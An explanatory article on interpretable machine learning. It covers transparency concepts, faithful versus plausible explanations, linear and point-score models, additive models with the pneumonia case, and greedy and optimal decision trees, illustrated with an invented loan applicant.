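# From interpretable models to black boxes, and where attention and concept bottleneck models fit

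## What makes a model interpretable

A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a scan shows a tumor. The model is interpretable if a person can read and check its computation without a second model to explain it. Examples include a short scoring formula and a small decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A model is a black box if its computation is too large or complicated for a person to follow, or if its owner keeps the computation secret. Deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of arithmetic, are usually black boxes.

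Researchers have not agreed on a much stricter definition than that. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed papers that called their models interpretable and found that few defined the word and that they used it for different properties. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because what makes a model readable depends on the field that uses it.

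### Features, training and test accuracy

A hypothetical loan applicant has 2 missed payments, debt equal to 45% of income, and 6 years of credit history. Each of these facts is a feature, or input to the model. The lender has a table of past borrowers, with one row per person, one column per feature, and a final column (the label) that records whether the person repaid. Data in this form, where each column has a stated meaning, is called tabular data. Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

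A model can match past borrowers closely and still predict poorly for new ones, because with enough adjustable numbers it can reproduce coincidences in the table along with its patterns. For example, if the only two past borrowers with exactly 2 missed payments and 6 years of history both happened to default, such a model may predict default for everyone like them. To detect this problem, called overfitting, the lender sets some rows aside, trains the model on the rest, and measures its test accuracy, the share of set-aside rows it predicts correctly.

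A bad model can score well on test data. The later, published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes an image dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball and still score well on the test images, where the same coincidence holds. Someone who could read the classifier's rule would see the problem. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when test accuracy leaves out something they care about. For example, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) and gives interpretability as a reason. One feature in its models is the debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. A person who sees that feature in the formula can ask whether the score is easy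 to game, which a test on old data would not show.

### Black boxes and post-hoc explanations

The two kinds of black box need different remedies. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, belongs to a company that does not publish the formula. Outsiders do not know how complicated the formula is, and publishing it might be enough to make the tool understandable. Publishing a deep network helps much less, because people can download all of its numbers and still have no idea why it produced a given output.

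A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction, produced afterwards by a separate method. According to Rudin, the most common form is a second, simpler model that copies most of the black box's behavior. Lipton also lists sentences of text, pictures of what a network responds to, and sets of similar past cases ("this tumor looks like these tumors").

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant and sends the reason "debt too high relative to income." A clerk can take that reason from an interpretable model's computation and check it, but with a black box, a separate post-hoc method has to produce the reason. The applicant cannot tell from the letter which kind of model was used. Post-hoc methods let the lender keep whatever model predicts best and add the explanation later. They can also go wrong in several ways, and to describe these failures we first need to distinguish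 a faithful explanation from a plausible one.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this confusion is dangerous. They describe a text generator trained on explanations written by humans. The training makes its output sound like a human explanation, but doesn't tie the text to the computation behind the prediction. A judge who reads such text alongside a prediction about reoffending might believe that it gives the model's basis for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider that an unfaithful explanation that convinces the judge may be the worst case.

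Neither users' opinions of an explanation nor their performance with it can establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

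Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and each test brings an assumption with it:

- Erasure: delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. This assumes that inputs contribute separately, which is often false in a network.
- Agreement: where the explanation is itself a model, count how often its predictions match the original's. This assumes that models with the same outputs compute them in the same way. Two models can agree on nearly every case and use different features.
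- Consistency: check that similar inputs with similar predictions receive similar explanations. A failure counts against the method, but a pass on some inputs proves little about the rest.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because conclusions from faithfulness tests can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

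Jacovi and Goldberg disagree in part with Rudin, who holds that interpretable models supply their own explanations and that these are faithful to the computation. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Rudin seems right about models that a person can read from input to output, since the explanation and the computation are the same thing. The objection is stronger when only one part of a large network is readable, because that part may not drive the prediction, and someone has to test whether it does.

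### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separates three things that people may mean when they say they understand how a model works.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A short list of rules is simulatable: refuse if the applicant has more than 3 missed payments; otherwise refuse if debt exceeds 40% of income; otherwise approve. It takes a few seconds to check that the invented applicant clears the first rule and is refused under the second. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, is not simulatable if it has 10,000 features, because one prediction would take about 14 hours at five seconds per multiplication.

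A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. A decision tree with questions such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150?" is decomposable. A linear model with only three inputs is not, if those inputs are anonymous columns or blends of forty bank records that nobody can name. Lipton cautions that even in a decomposable model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight correctly describes how the model uses that feature, but it may be a poor guide to what vaccines do.

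Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For ordinary linear regression, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single best set of weights, provided that no feature merely repeats the others. Deep networks lack this transparency because nobody can guarantee in advance that their training methods will work on a new problem. The property is useful to an engineer who must retrain a model automatically every week, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why she was refused. Lipton notes that people are not transparent in any of the three senses.

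The use of these terms has shifted somewhat. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) sorted sixteen current methods by Lipton's scheme. They class decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. They class nearest-neighbor methods, which predict from the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent because the route from input to output can be inspected. Lipton applied that term to the training procedure, so a claim of "algorithmic transparency" can refer to either.

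### Why the families do not lie on one line

According to Lipton, a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He therefore rejects ranking model families by readability, with linear models and trees at the top and neural networks at the bottom.

A network with 3 inputs, 4 hidden units (intermediate sums) and 1 output contains 21 numbers and needs 16 multiplications per prediction, so anyone with a calculator can trace it. A decision tree with 5,000 leaves (end points) contains 4,999 questions. If the tree is well balanced, a prediction for one applicant uses only 12 or 13 of them and is easy to follow. But no one can hold the whole tree in mind or say how it treats applicants in general. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may be two properties, one about the size of the model and one about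 the work per prediction.

| Model | Can a person work through it? | Does each part have a meaning? | Does training have guarantees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 named features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 10,000 named features | No | Yes | Yes, with enough data |
| Tree, 5,000 leaves, named features | One path, but not the whole | Yes | Few: the usual method picks each question in turn and may miss the best tree |
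| Network, 3 named inputs, 4 hidden units | Yes | Inputs only | No |

A small network is hard to classify as interpretable or not, because a person can reproduce its answer exactly and still be unable to say what a hidden unit stands for.

A model's interpretability depends as much on what its inputs mean as on its size. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts tabular data with raw data such as images and sound, where a single pixel or bit is meaningless by itself. For tabular data, a sparse model (one that uses few features, rules or non-zero weights) is usually easier to read. For photographs, sparsity is the wrong goal, because a classifier that relied on five pixels would be small but make no sense to anyone.

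Their definition allows for this. An interpretable model, for Rudin and colleagues, is one that obeys constraints, chosen to suit the domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier to understand. In symbols, training looks for the model f that minimizes

average loss(f) + C × penalty(f)

where the loss measures prediction errors and the penalty measures whatever makes a model hard to read in that domain. For a tree, the penalty might be the number of leaves. If C is 0.01 and the loss is the share of wrong predictions, an extra leaf must remove at least one error per hundred cases to earn its place. Designers can also impose hard limits, such as a rule that more missed payments may never improve a score. The choice of penalty remains a human judgment, and a badly chosen one will yield a model that satisfies the formula and that nobody can use.

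### Accuracy, description and audience

A model that meets such constraints still has to predict well and give its readers information they need. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposes three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Test accuracy measures this, but Murdoch, Singh and colleagues would also check that errors are not concentrated in one group and that the model does not change dramatically when a few rows are missing. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about.

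A printout of 10,000 weights describes a linear model perfectly but is useless to a loan applicant who wants to know what she could change. A regulator may instead want to know how the same model treats different groups. Murdoch and colleagues also describe a common tradeoff, in which simple models are easy to describe accurately but sometimes predict less well on complex data, while complicated models can predict better but are harder to describe accurately.

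The best-known picture of that conflict is a chart from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, asserts an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees the reverse. The accompanying chart places the names of model families between two axes, learning performance and explainability. It plots no data, and Gunning and Aha call it "notional" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019).

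Rudin objects that neither axis of the chart has units, yet the chart looks like the result of an experiment comparing every method on one dataset. The explainability axis also gives decision trees a single position, whether a tree has 5 leaves or 5,000. Billa and colleagues decline to score interpretability across different kinds of model because they see no objective way to do it, and they point to an earlier attempt whose criteria ranked decision trees low. The chart contains no measurements on real datasets, which are needed to determine whether a lender must give up accuracy to get a readable model.

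## Linear models, point scores and additive models

A model that adds up one contribution per feature is among the easiest to read, because a person can examine each contribution separately. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight. A point score replaces the weights with small whole numbers so people can do the sum in their heads. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, which helps when a feature matters more in one part of its range than in another.

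### Logistic regression

Suppose the lender trains a logistic regression on its past borrowers and obtains this formula (the numbers are invented):

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.04 × debt percentage − 0.10 × years of history

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the applicant from the previous section (2 missed payments, 45% debt, 6 years of history), the log-odds are −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.8 − 0.6 = −0.2. The model converts log-odds s to a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^−s), which is about 45% for her. The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1.

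One more missed payment adds 0.8 to anyone's log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The change in probability depends on the applicant's starting probability. A third missed payment would raise this applicant's probability of default from 45% to 65%. Someone with log-odds of −3.0 would go from about 5% to 10%.

The size of a weight also depends on the units. The weight on debt is much smaller than the weight on missed payments, but it applies to each percentage point, and debt contributes more to this applicant's total (1.8 against 1.6). If the lender recorded debt as a fraction, 0.45, the weight would be 4 and every prediction would stay the same.

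Training chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For each past borrower, the logistic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a borrower like this applicant, the loss is about 0.80 after a default and 0.60 after repayment. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss, such as 4.6 when the model gave the actual outcome a 1% chance.

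### Point scores

The lender can turn the formula into points by adding 2 for each missed payment and 1 for each full 10% of income owed, then subtracting 1 for each full 4 years of history.

| Feature | Applicant | Contribution to log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | +1.6 | 4 |
| Debt | 45% of income | +1.8 | 4 |
| Credit history | 6 years | −0.6 | −1 |
| Total | | +2.8 | 7 |

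Each point is worth 0.4 on the log-odds scale, so the constant of −3.0 equals −7.5 points. The applicant's log-odds are therefore (7 − 7.5) × 0.4 = −0.2, exactly as before.

The exact match is partly luck, because the score counts only full steps and the two resulting errors cancel. Leaving out the remaining 5 percentage points of debt lowers her log-odds by 0.2, and leaving out the remaining 2 years of history raises them by 0.2. Another applicant with the same missed payments, 49% debt and 4 years of history also scores 7 and gets 45%, but the original formula gives 54%.

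Doctors use a score of this kind, CHADS2, to assess the risk of stroke (reproduced in Ustun and Rudin, 2016, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*). It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means a risk of 18.2%. A 78-year-old with diabetes and an earlier stroke has 4 points and a risk of 8.5%.

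A panel of experts chose the features and points in CHADS2. Other scores come from rounding the weights of a logistic regression. Ustun and Rudin object that when a score built either way performs poorly, nobody can tell whether a better score of the same size exists.

### Choosing the features and the points

A lender with 200 candidate features may want a formula that uses only five. The usual tool is the lasso, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

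average loss + C × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

The w's are the weights, excluding the constant, and a larger C penalizes them more. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 × C to the penalty, so a feature enters the formula only if it reduces the loss by more than that. Many features don't, and their weights stay at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would add only 0.0001 × C for the same step, so it shrinks weights but rarely removes any. Modelers normally put the features on a common scale first, since otherwise the penalty on the weight for debt would depend on whether the lender wrote 45 or 0.45.

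The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps. In the simplest case (uncorrelated features on a common scale, with squared error as the loss), it moves every weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 might become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. To keep only the first feature, the lasso would have to subtract at least 0.5, which would leave the first weight at 0.4 or less. Rudin and colleagues warn that for this reason lasso models get worse as they become very sparse, and that rounding the weights to whole numbers makes them worse still. In their example, a model has weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and many others between 0.05 and 0.31. Rounding keeps the first two features but sets the small weights to zero, although together they may have carried a lot of information.

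Ustun and Rudin avoid both problems by searching for the best whole-number score directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimizes

average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights)

over weights that must be small integers, for example from −5 to 5. The penalty counts features and ignores the size of their weights, so it doesn't shrink the ones that remain. C₀ is the most average fit that the designer will give up to remove one feature. Designers can add rules of their own, such as a limit of ten features or a cap on the difference in predictions between two groups. An older relative, SLIM, minimizes the number of wrong yes-or-no answers and gives no probabilities. It took under 10 minutes on a dataset of 1,922 cases, according to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey of readable models.

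The search is hard because 20 features with 11 possible point values each give about 7 × 10^20 candidate scores. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat surface that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM combines many such surfaces into an approximation of the loss that is easier to compute. The true minimum lies between the lowest value of this approximation and the loss of the best score found so far. When the two values meet, the algorithm has proved that no better score exists under the designer's rules.

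The standard version of this algorithm stalled on an artificial dataset of 50,000 rows and 20 features, and after six hours it had found only a poor score. Ustun and Rudin's version splits the possible weights into regions and discards any region that provably cannot contain the best score. It came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and reached the optimum in 234 minutes.

If the best possible score is still poor, the designer knows that the rules are too strict and can relax them. The proof covers only the training data, so the lender still needs set-aside rows to check how well the score works on new borrowers. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit at thousands of rows and tens of features for about an hour of computing. They also report that intensive care units use a RiskSLIM score called 2HELPS2B to make treatment decisions.

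### Additive models and their curves

A single weight on debt means that going from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds by as much as going from 40% to 50%. That may be wrong, because borrowers might cope easily with any debt up to 30% of income and struggle soon after. A generalized additive model drops the restriction to straight lines:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a function of one feature, and training finds its shape from the data. The link function g connects the sum to the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is the log-odds, and for a quantity such as a price, it may leave the value unchanged. Logistic regression is the special case in which g is the log-odds and every f is a straight line.

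A person reads such a model by plotting each function as a curve, with the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. If the lender's constant is −1.5 and the three curves give contributions of +0.9 for 2 missed payments, +0.5 for debt of 45% and −0.1 for 6 years of history, the total is again −0.2. The clerk can also see how each contribution would change if the applicant's values were higher or lower, for example whether the debt curve drops sharply just below 40%.

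Older additive models usually draw their curves with splines, smooth pieces joined end to end, which tend to smooth away sudden jumps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves out of small steps. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the EBM as part of a software package, and *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describe the procedure:

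1. Sort the values of each feature into bins and start every curve flat.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using only the first feature.
3. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and add the result to that feature's curve. With a rate of 0.01, a tree that calls for +0.5 above 40% debt raises that part of the curve by 0.005.
4. Do the same for the second feature, then the third, and so on. After the last feature, return to the first and repeat for many rounds.

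Boosting builds a model from many small corrections to its own errors. In ordinary boosting, each tree can combine any of the features, so the model doesn't separate into one curve per feature. In an EBM, each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for debt can be combined into a single table with one number per bin. To make a prediction, the model looks up one number per feature and adds them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says that training requires a lot of computation.

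EBMs also repeat the fitting on many random samples of the rows and average the results. The spread of these results gives each curve a rough uncertainty band. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) changes the fitting procedure. One of its algorithms picks the next feature at random, fits each tree to a random subset of rows, and averages the trees instead of adding them up as an ordinary EBM does.

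A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each feature and adds up the outputs. Nobody can read the weights inside those networks, but each network takes only one input, so a plot of its output over that input's range shows everything it does. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) explain that training randomly switches off some of the networks at each step, which pushes each network to predict something by itself instead of merely correcting the others. They list several drawbacks, including many adjustable settings and weaker predictions than networks that mix all features freely.

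Their own design adds a larger network that takes all the features as input together. This should improve the predictions, but the curves then account for only part of each prediction, and the rest comes from a network that a person cannot follow. A reader of the debt curve could no longer be sure that lower debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but that the project chose logistic regression for use on patients.

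The reason was a rule from another system in the project, which produced readable if-then rules. It stated that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from a conference of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Because asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below average. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

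Testing on set-aside patients could not have caught this, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. The project could have removed asthma from the training data and retrained the neural network. But the researchers worried that the network might contain other dangerous patterns that the rules had missed. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Nobody seems to have shown directly that the network had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues say it certainly had, while the 2017 slides say "probably."

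Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a plot in which having asthma lowered the risk score. The plots also exposed several things that the original project had not noticed:

- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.
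- The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The dataset turned out to contain no readings in that range, because the hospitals had entered normal or unmeasured rates as 0. This applied to 91% of patients.
- Risk was flat up to age 50 and climbed steeply from 66 to 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second may be an accident of the data.

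A doctor can correct an additive model by redrawing one curve or setting it to zero, without changing the others, which is far easier than repairing a neural network. But the doctor has to estimate the right value for asthma, because almost nobody with asthma went untreated and so the value can't be learned from the data. If chronic lung disease is common among the asthmatic patients, its curve may also retain some of the misleading pattern after the asthma term is removed.

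Whether the pneumonia model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out in slides that the original version is correct for an insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. A hospital deciding whom to treat needs the repaired version.

Caruana and colleagues also applied the method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 curves, which is more than anyone will study. But a doctor can sort a single patient's contributions by size and read only the largest, since fewer than 100 contributions usually mattered for each patient.

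### How readers go wrong

Everything in these models is open to inspection, and people still misread them. One cause is correlation between features. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, predict a child's age from height and body weight, both on a common scale. Older children are taller and heavier, but the best linear model is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × body weight

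The coefficient (another word for a model's weight) for body weight is negative because it compares children of the same height, among whom the heavier child tends to be younger. With body weight as the only feature, the coefficient would be −0.94 + 0.9 × 2.12, or about +0.97, where 0.9 is the correlation between the two features. Both coefficients are correct, but the second compares children without holding height fixed.

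When two features are closely correlated, very different coefficients can also give almost the same predictions. Suppose the lender adds a column for warning letters and has sent one letter for nearly every missed payment. Coefficients of 0.8 on missed payments and 0 on letters then predict almost the same as 0 and 0.8, or 1.8 and −1.0. A few rows of data may determine which pair training returns, and a clerk who saw only the third would conclude that warning letters make people safer borrowers. The lasso will often keep one of the two features and drop the other, which looks like evidence that the dropped one doesn't matter. An EBM cycles through the features in small steps, so it tends to split the effect between the two curves, and each looks weaker than it would alone.

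Engineered features cause a different problem. Analysts often add transformed copies of a feature, such as its square, so that a linear model can fit a curve. If the formula contains 0.10 × debt − 0.001 × debt², the combined effect on risk rises until debt reaches 50% and then falls, even though the positive coefficient alone suggests that more debt always means more risk. Neither coefficient means much by itself, since an applicant's debt can't change while its square stays fixed. Plotting the two terms as one curve solves this, but a plot doesn't help if the feature itself has no meaning. Even a feature with an ordinary name can mislead. Taken literally, the "heart rate" column in the pneumonia data would mean that nine in ten patients had no pulse.

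A coefficient or curve describes the model's predictions, and the most tempting mistake is to read it as a causal effect. If the applicant cuts her debt from 45% to 35% of income, the lender's logistic regression will lower her predicted risk from 45% to about 35%. Her actual risk of default may not fall if high debt was only a sign of unstable work. In the readmission study, the six largest contributions for one patient were all drugs, including chemotherapy drugs and treatments for nausea, and together they added about 1.5 to her log-odds. Her cancer was probably responding badly to treatment, and taking away the drugs would not have kept her out of the hospital.

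Caruana and colleagues caution that the curves explain the model's predictions accurately but rest on correlations, and that they would change if the model were retrained with features added or removed. Cutoffs also need careful interpretation. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, describe an additive model made of simple threshold rules and apply it to patients with a liver disease. The model flags bilirubin, a substance measured in blood tests, at 5.94 or above, while the normal range ends at 1.2. Patients at or above the cutoff include unusually many advanced cases. Zhao and Welsch stress that it is not a diagnostic threshold, and a patient with a level of 4 is below it but still well above the normal range.

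Some patterns do not fit into a sum of separate curves. Suppose high debt raises the log-odds of default by 2 for people with a short credit history and makes no difference for people with a long one. An additive model has one debt curve for everybody, so it will understate the risk for high-debt borrowers with short histories and overstate it for those with long ones, and the plots will not show the error.

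Such a pattern is an interaction, and an additive model can include it through a pairwise term, f(debt, years), which a reader can view as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues first fit the single-feature curves, then rank every pair by how much of the remaining error it explains, and keep the best. For pneumonia they kept 10 of 1,035 pairs. In the age and cancer pair, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because some had childhood cancers that doctors had been unable to cure.

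Pairwise terms make the single-feature curves harder to interpret, because the debt curve no longer shows the whole effect of debt. Each pairwise term also covers only two features. If high debt is dangerous only for people with a short history and a recent missed payment, the model needs a term in three features, which a flat heat map can't show. Rudin and colleagues recommend decision trees for data with many such combinations.

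## Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree makes each prediction by following one path from the top question (the root) down to a leaf. Each question applies only to people who gave certain answers to the questions above it, so a tree can treat high debt as a risk only for borrowers who also have a short credit history and a recent missed payment. A rule list puts similar conditions into a single sequence of if-then statements. Small trees and rule lists are simulatable, and the main difficulty is finding a small one that predicts well.

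### Growing a tree one question at a time

Suppose the lender has records of 100 loans, 40 of which ended in default. The usual training method tries every yes-or-no question it can form from the features, such as "two or more missed payments?", and keeps the one that best separates defaults from repayments. CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method from 1984 that is still in wide use, compares questions by Gini impurity. For a group of loans in which a share p defaulted,

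Gini impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

This is 0 if every loan in the group ended the same way and 0.5 if half of them defaulted.

| Group | Loans | Defaults | p | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Two or more missed payments | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Fewer than two | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

CART scores the question by averaging the impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size, which gives 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.36, down from 0.48 before the split. Asking whether debt exceeds 40% of income would produce one group of 50 loans with 26 defaults and another of 50 with 14, for a weighted impurity of 0.45. The question about missed payments lowers impurity more, so CART puts it at the root.

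The applicant from the earlier sections has 2 missed payments, so she joins the group of 40. If the tree stopped here, it would predict default for her, with a probability of 70%.

CART then repeats the procedure inside each group. Among the 40 loans with two or more missed payments, 25 borrowers had debt above 40% of income, and 20 of them defaulted. Of the other 15, 8 defaulted. The debt question lowers the impurity of this group from 0.42 to 0.39, so CART may add it, and the applicant, with debt of 45%, would end in a leaf where 80% defaulted. Adding the question would change no one's predicted label, because more than half of the borrowers in each new leaf defaulted.

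The tree stops growing at a limit, such as a minimum number of loans per leaf, and the method may then prune branches that contribute little. C4.5, another common method, works the same way but measures disorder with entropy instead of Gini impurity.

### Why this can miss the best tree

CART is greedy. It chooses the split that looks best at each step and never revisits earlier ones. This fails when two splits are useful only together. In an artificial example, new customers default on large loans and existing customers default on small ones, with 25 loans in each of the four combinations. Splitting on loan size or customer type alone leaves two groups in which half the loans are defaults, so impurity stays at 0.5. A third feature that happens to divide the loans into two groups of 50, with 28 defaults in one and 22 in the other, lowers impurity to 0.493. CART therefore puts this feature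 at the root, although it is nearly useless. The best tree splits on loan size and then customer type, and its four leaves classify every loan correctly.

Rudin and colleagues show the effect on Monk 2, a standard test dataset. CART built a tree with 16 leaves that got 69.4% of the test cases right. An algorithm that searched for the best tree overall found one with 9 leaves that got 73.2% right.

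The difference is usually smaller. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal trees on average, and up to 10 points less on some datasets. The paper itself shows that greedy choices reduce accuracy mainly near the root. Near the leaves, only a few questions remain, and choosing them greedily works almost as well as a full search.

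Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict new cases better than greedy ones. In 2018, Rudin wrote that the trees from one company's optimization software were reportedly often no better than CART's. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average, but that tuning their settings was essential. It also found that, contrary to common suspicions, their advantage did not fade with more data and they did not overfit more than greedy trees.

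### Searching for the best small tree

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced an algorithm called GOSDT that looks for the tree with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + C × number of leaves

If C = 0.01, a tree with one leaf that predicts repayment for all 100 borrowers is wrong about 40 of them and scores 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41. The tree that splits on missed payments has two leaves. It is wrong about the 12 borrowers in the first group who repaid and the 12 in the second who defaulted, so it scores 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26. Another leaf would lower the score only if it reduced error by more than one percentage point. Splitting again on debt doesn't reduce error, so it would raise the score to 0.27, even though it lowers Gini impurity.

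No computer could score every possible tree, so GOSDT uses bounds, which are proofs that whole families of trees cannot beat the best one found so far. If that is the two-leaf tree with a score of 0.26, the main bounds work as follows:

- **Number of leaves:** 26 leaves cost 0.26 before the tree makes a single mistake, so a better tree must have fewer.
- **Unfinished trees:** Suppose a tree starts with the debt question and keeps the 50 high-debt loans together in one leaf. That leaf is wrong about at least 24 loans, and the tree has at least two leaves. Its score is therefore at least 0.26, even if it goes on to predict the other 50 loans perfectly. GOSDT discards every tree that begins this way.
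- **Leaves with few errors:** In a table of 1,000 loans, a leaf with 9 wrong predictions is not worth splitting, because even a perfect split would save only 0.009 and the new leaf costs 0.01.
- **Identical cases:** If ten borrowers have the same value for every feature and three of them defaulted, any tree will be wrong about at least three. GOSDT adds these unavoidable errors to the lowest score that a group could reach.

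The algorithm also avoids solving the same problem twice. The 25 borrowers with high debt and two or more missed payments form the same group whichever question comes first, so GOSDT finds the best way to split them only once and stores the answer. For each group, it tracks the best score found so far and the lowest score still possible. As with RiskSLIM, the search ends when the two are equal for the full set of loans. If the lender stops it early, the gap between them is the most by which another tree could improve the score.

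Minimizing the number of errors is not always the right goal. If only 3% of borrowers default, a tree that predicts repayment for everyone is 97% accurate but identifies no defaults. GOSDT can instead minimize a weighted error, in which a missed default counts for more than a wrongly refused loan.

### The training time that remains

Even with these bounds, search time can grow exponentially with the number of features. Numerical features make this worse because GOSDT accepts only yes-or-no inputs. Considering every possible cutoff for a debt column with 1,000 different values takes 999 features. Some other methods save time by ignoring any cutoff between neighboring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

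In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for about 10 minutes of computing at thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no features. The number of rows matters less than the number of features, and Lin and colleagues say that GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of rows. Billa and colleagues' 2026 benchmark still found that methods that explicitly optimize for sparsity take significantly longer to train.

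Newer methods give up part of the guarantee for speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains a large boosted model of many small trees, then uses it to guess which parts of the search GOSDT can skip. Babbar and colleagues fully search only the top few levels, assuming greedy choices below them, then replace the greedy lower branches with optimal ones. They report that this is more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss of performance.

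### Rule lists and rule sets

The small lending policy in the first section, which checks missed payments and then debt, is a rule list. The clerk tries the rules in order, and the first one that applies gives the prediction. A rule set has no order and predicts "refuse" if any of its rules applies and "approve" if none does.

Any rule list can be drawn as a tree in which every question has a branch that ends immediately. Writing out the path to each leaf as a rule turns any tree into a rule list. But the translation may be much longer than the original. For example, a rule set might have two rules, one refusing applicants with missed payments and a short history, and the other refusing applicants with high debt and an unstable job. An equivalent tree needs seven leaves because it has to test debt and job on two separate branches.

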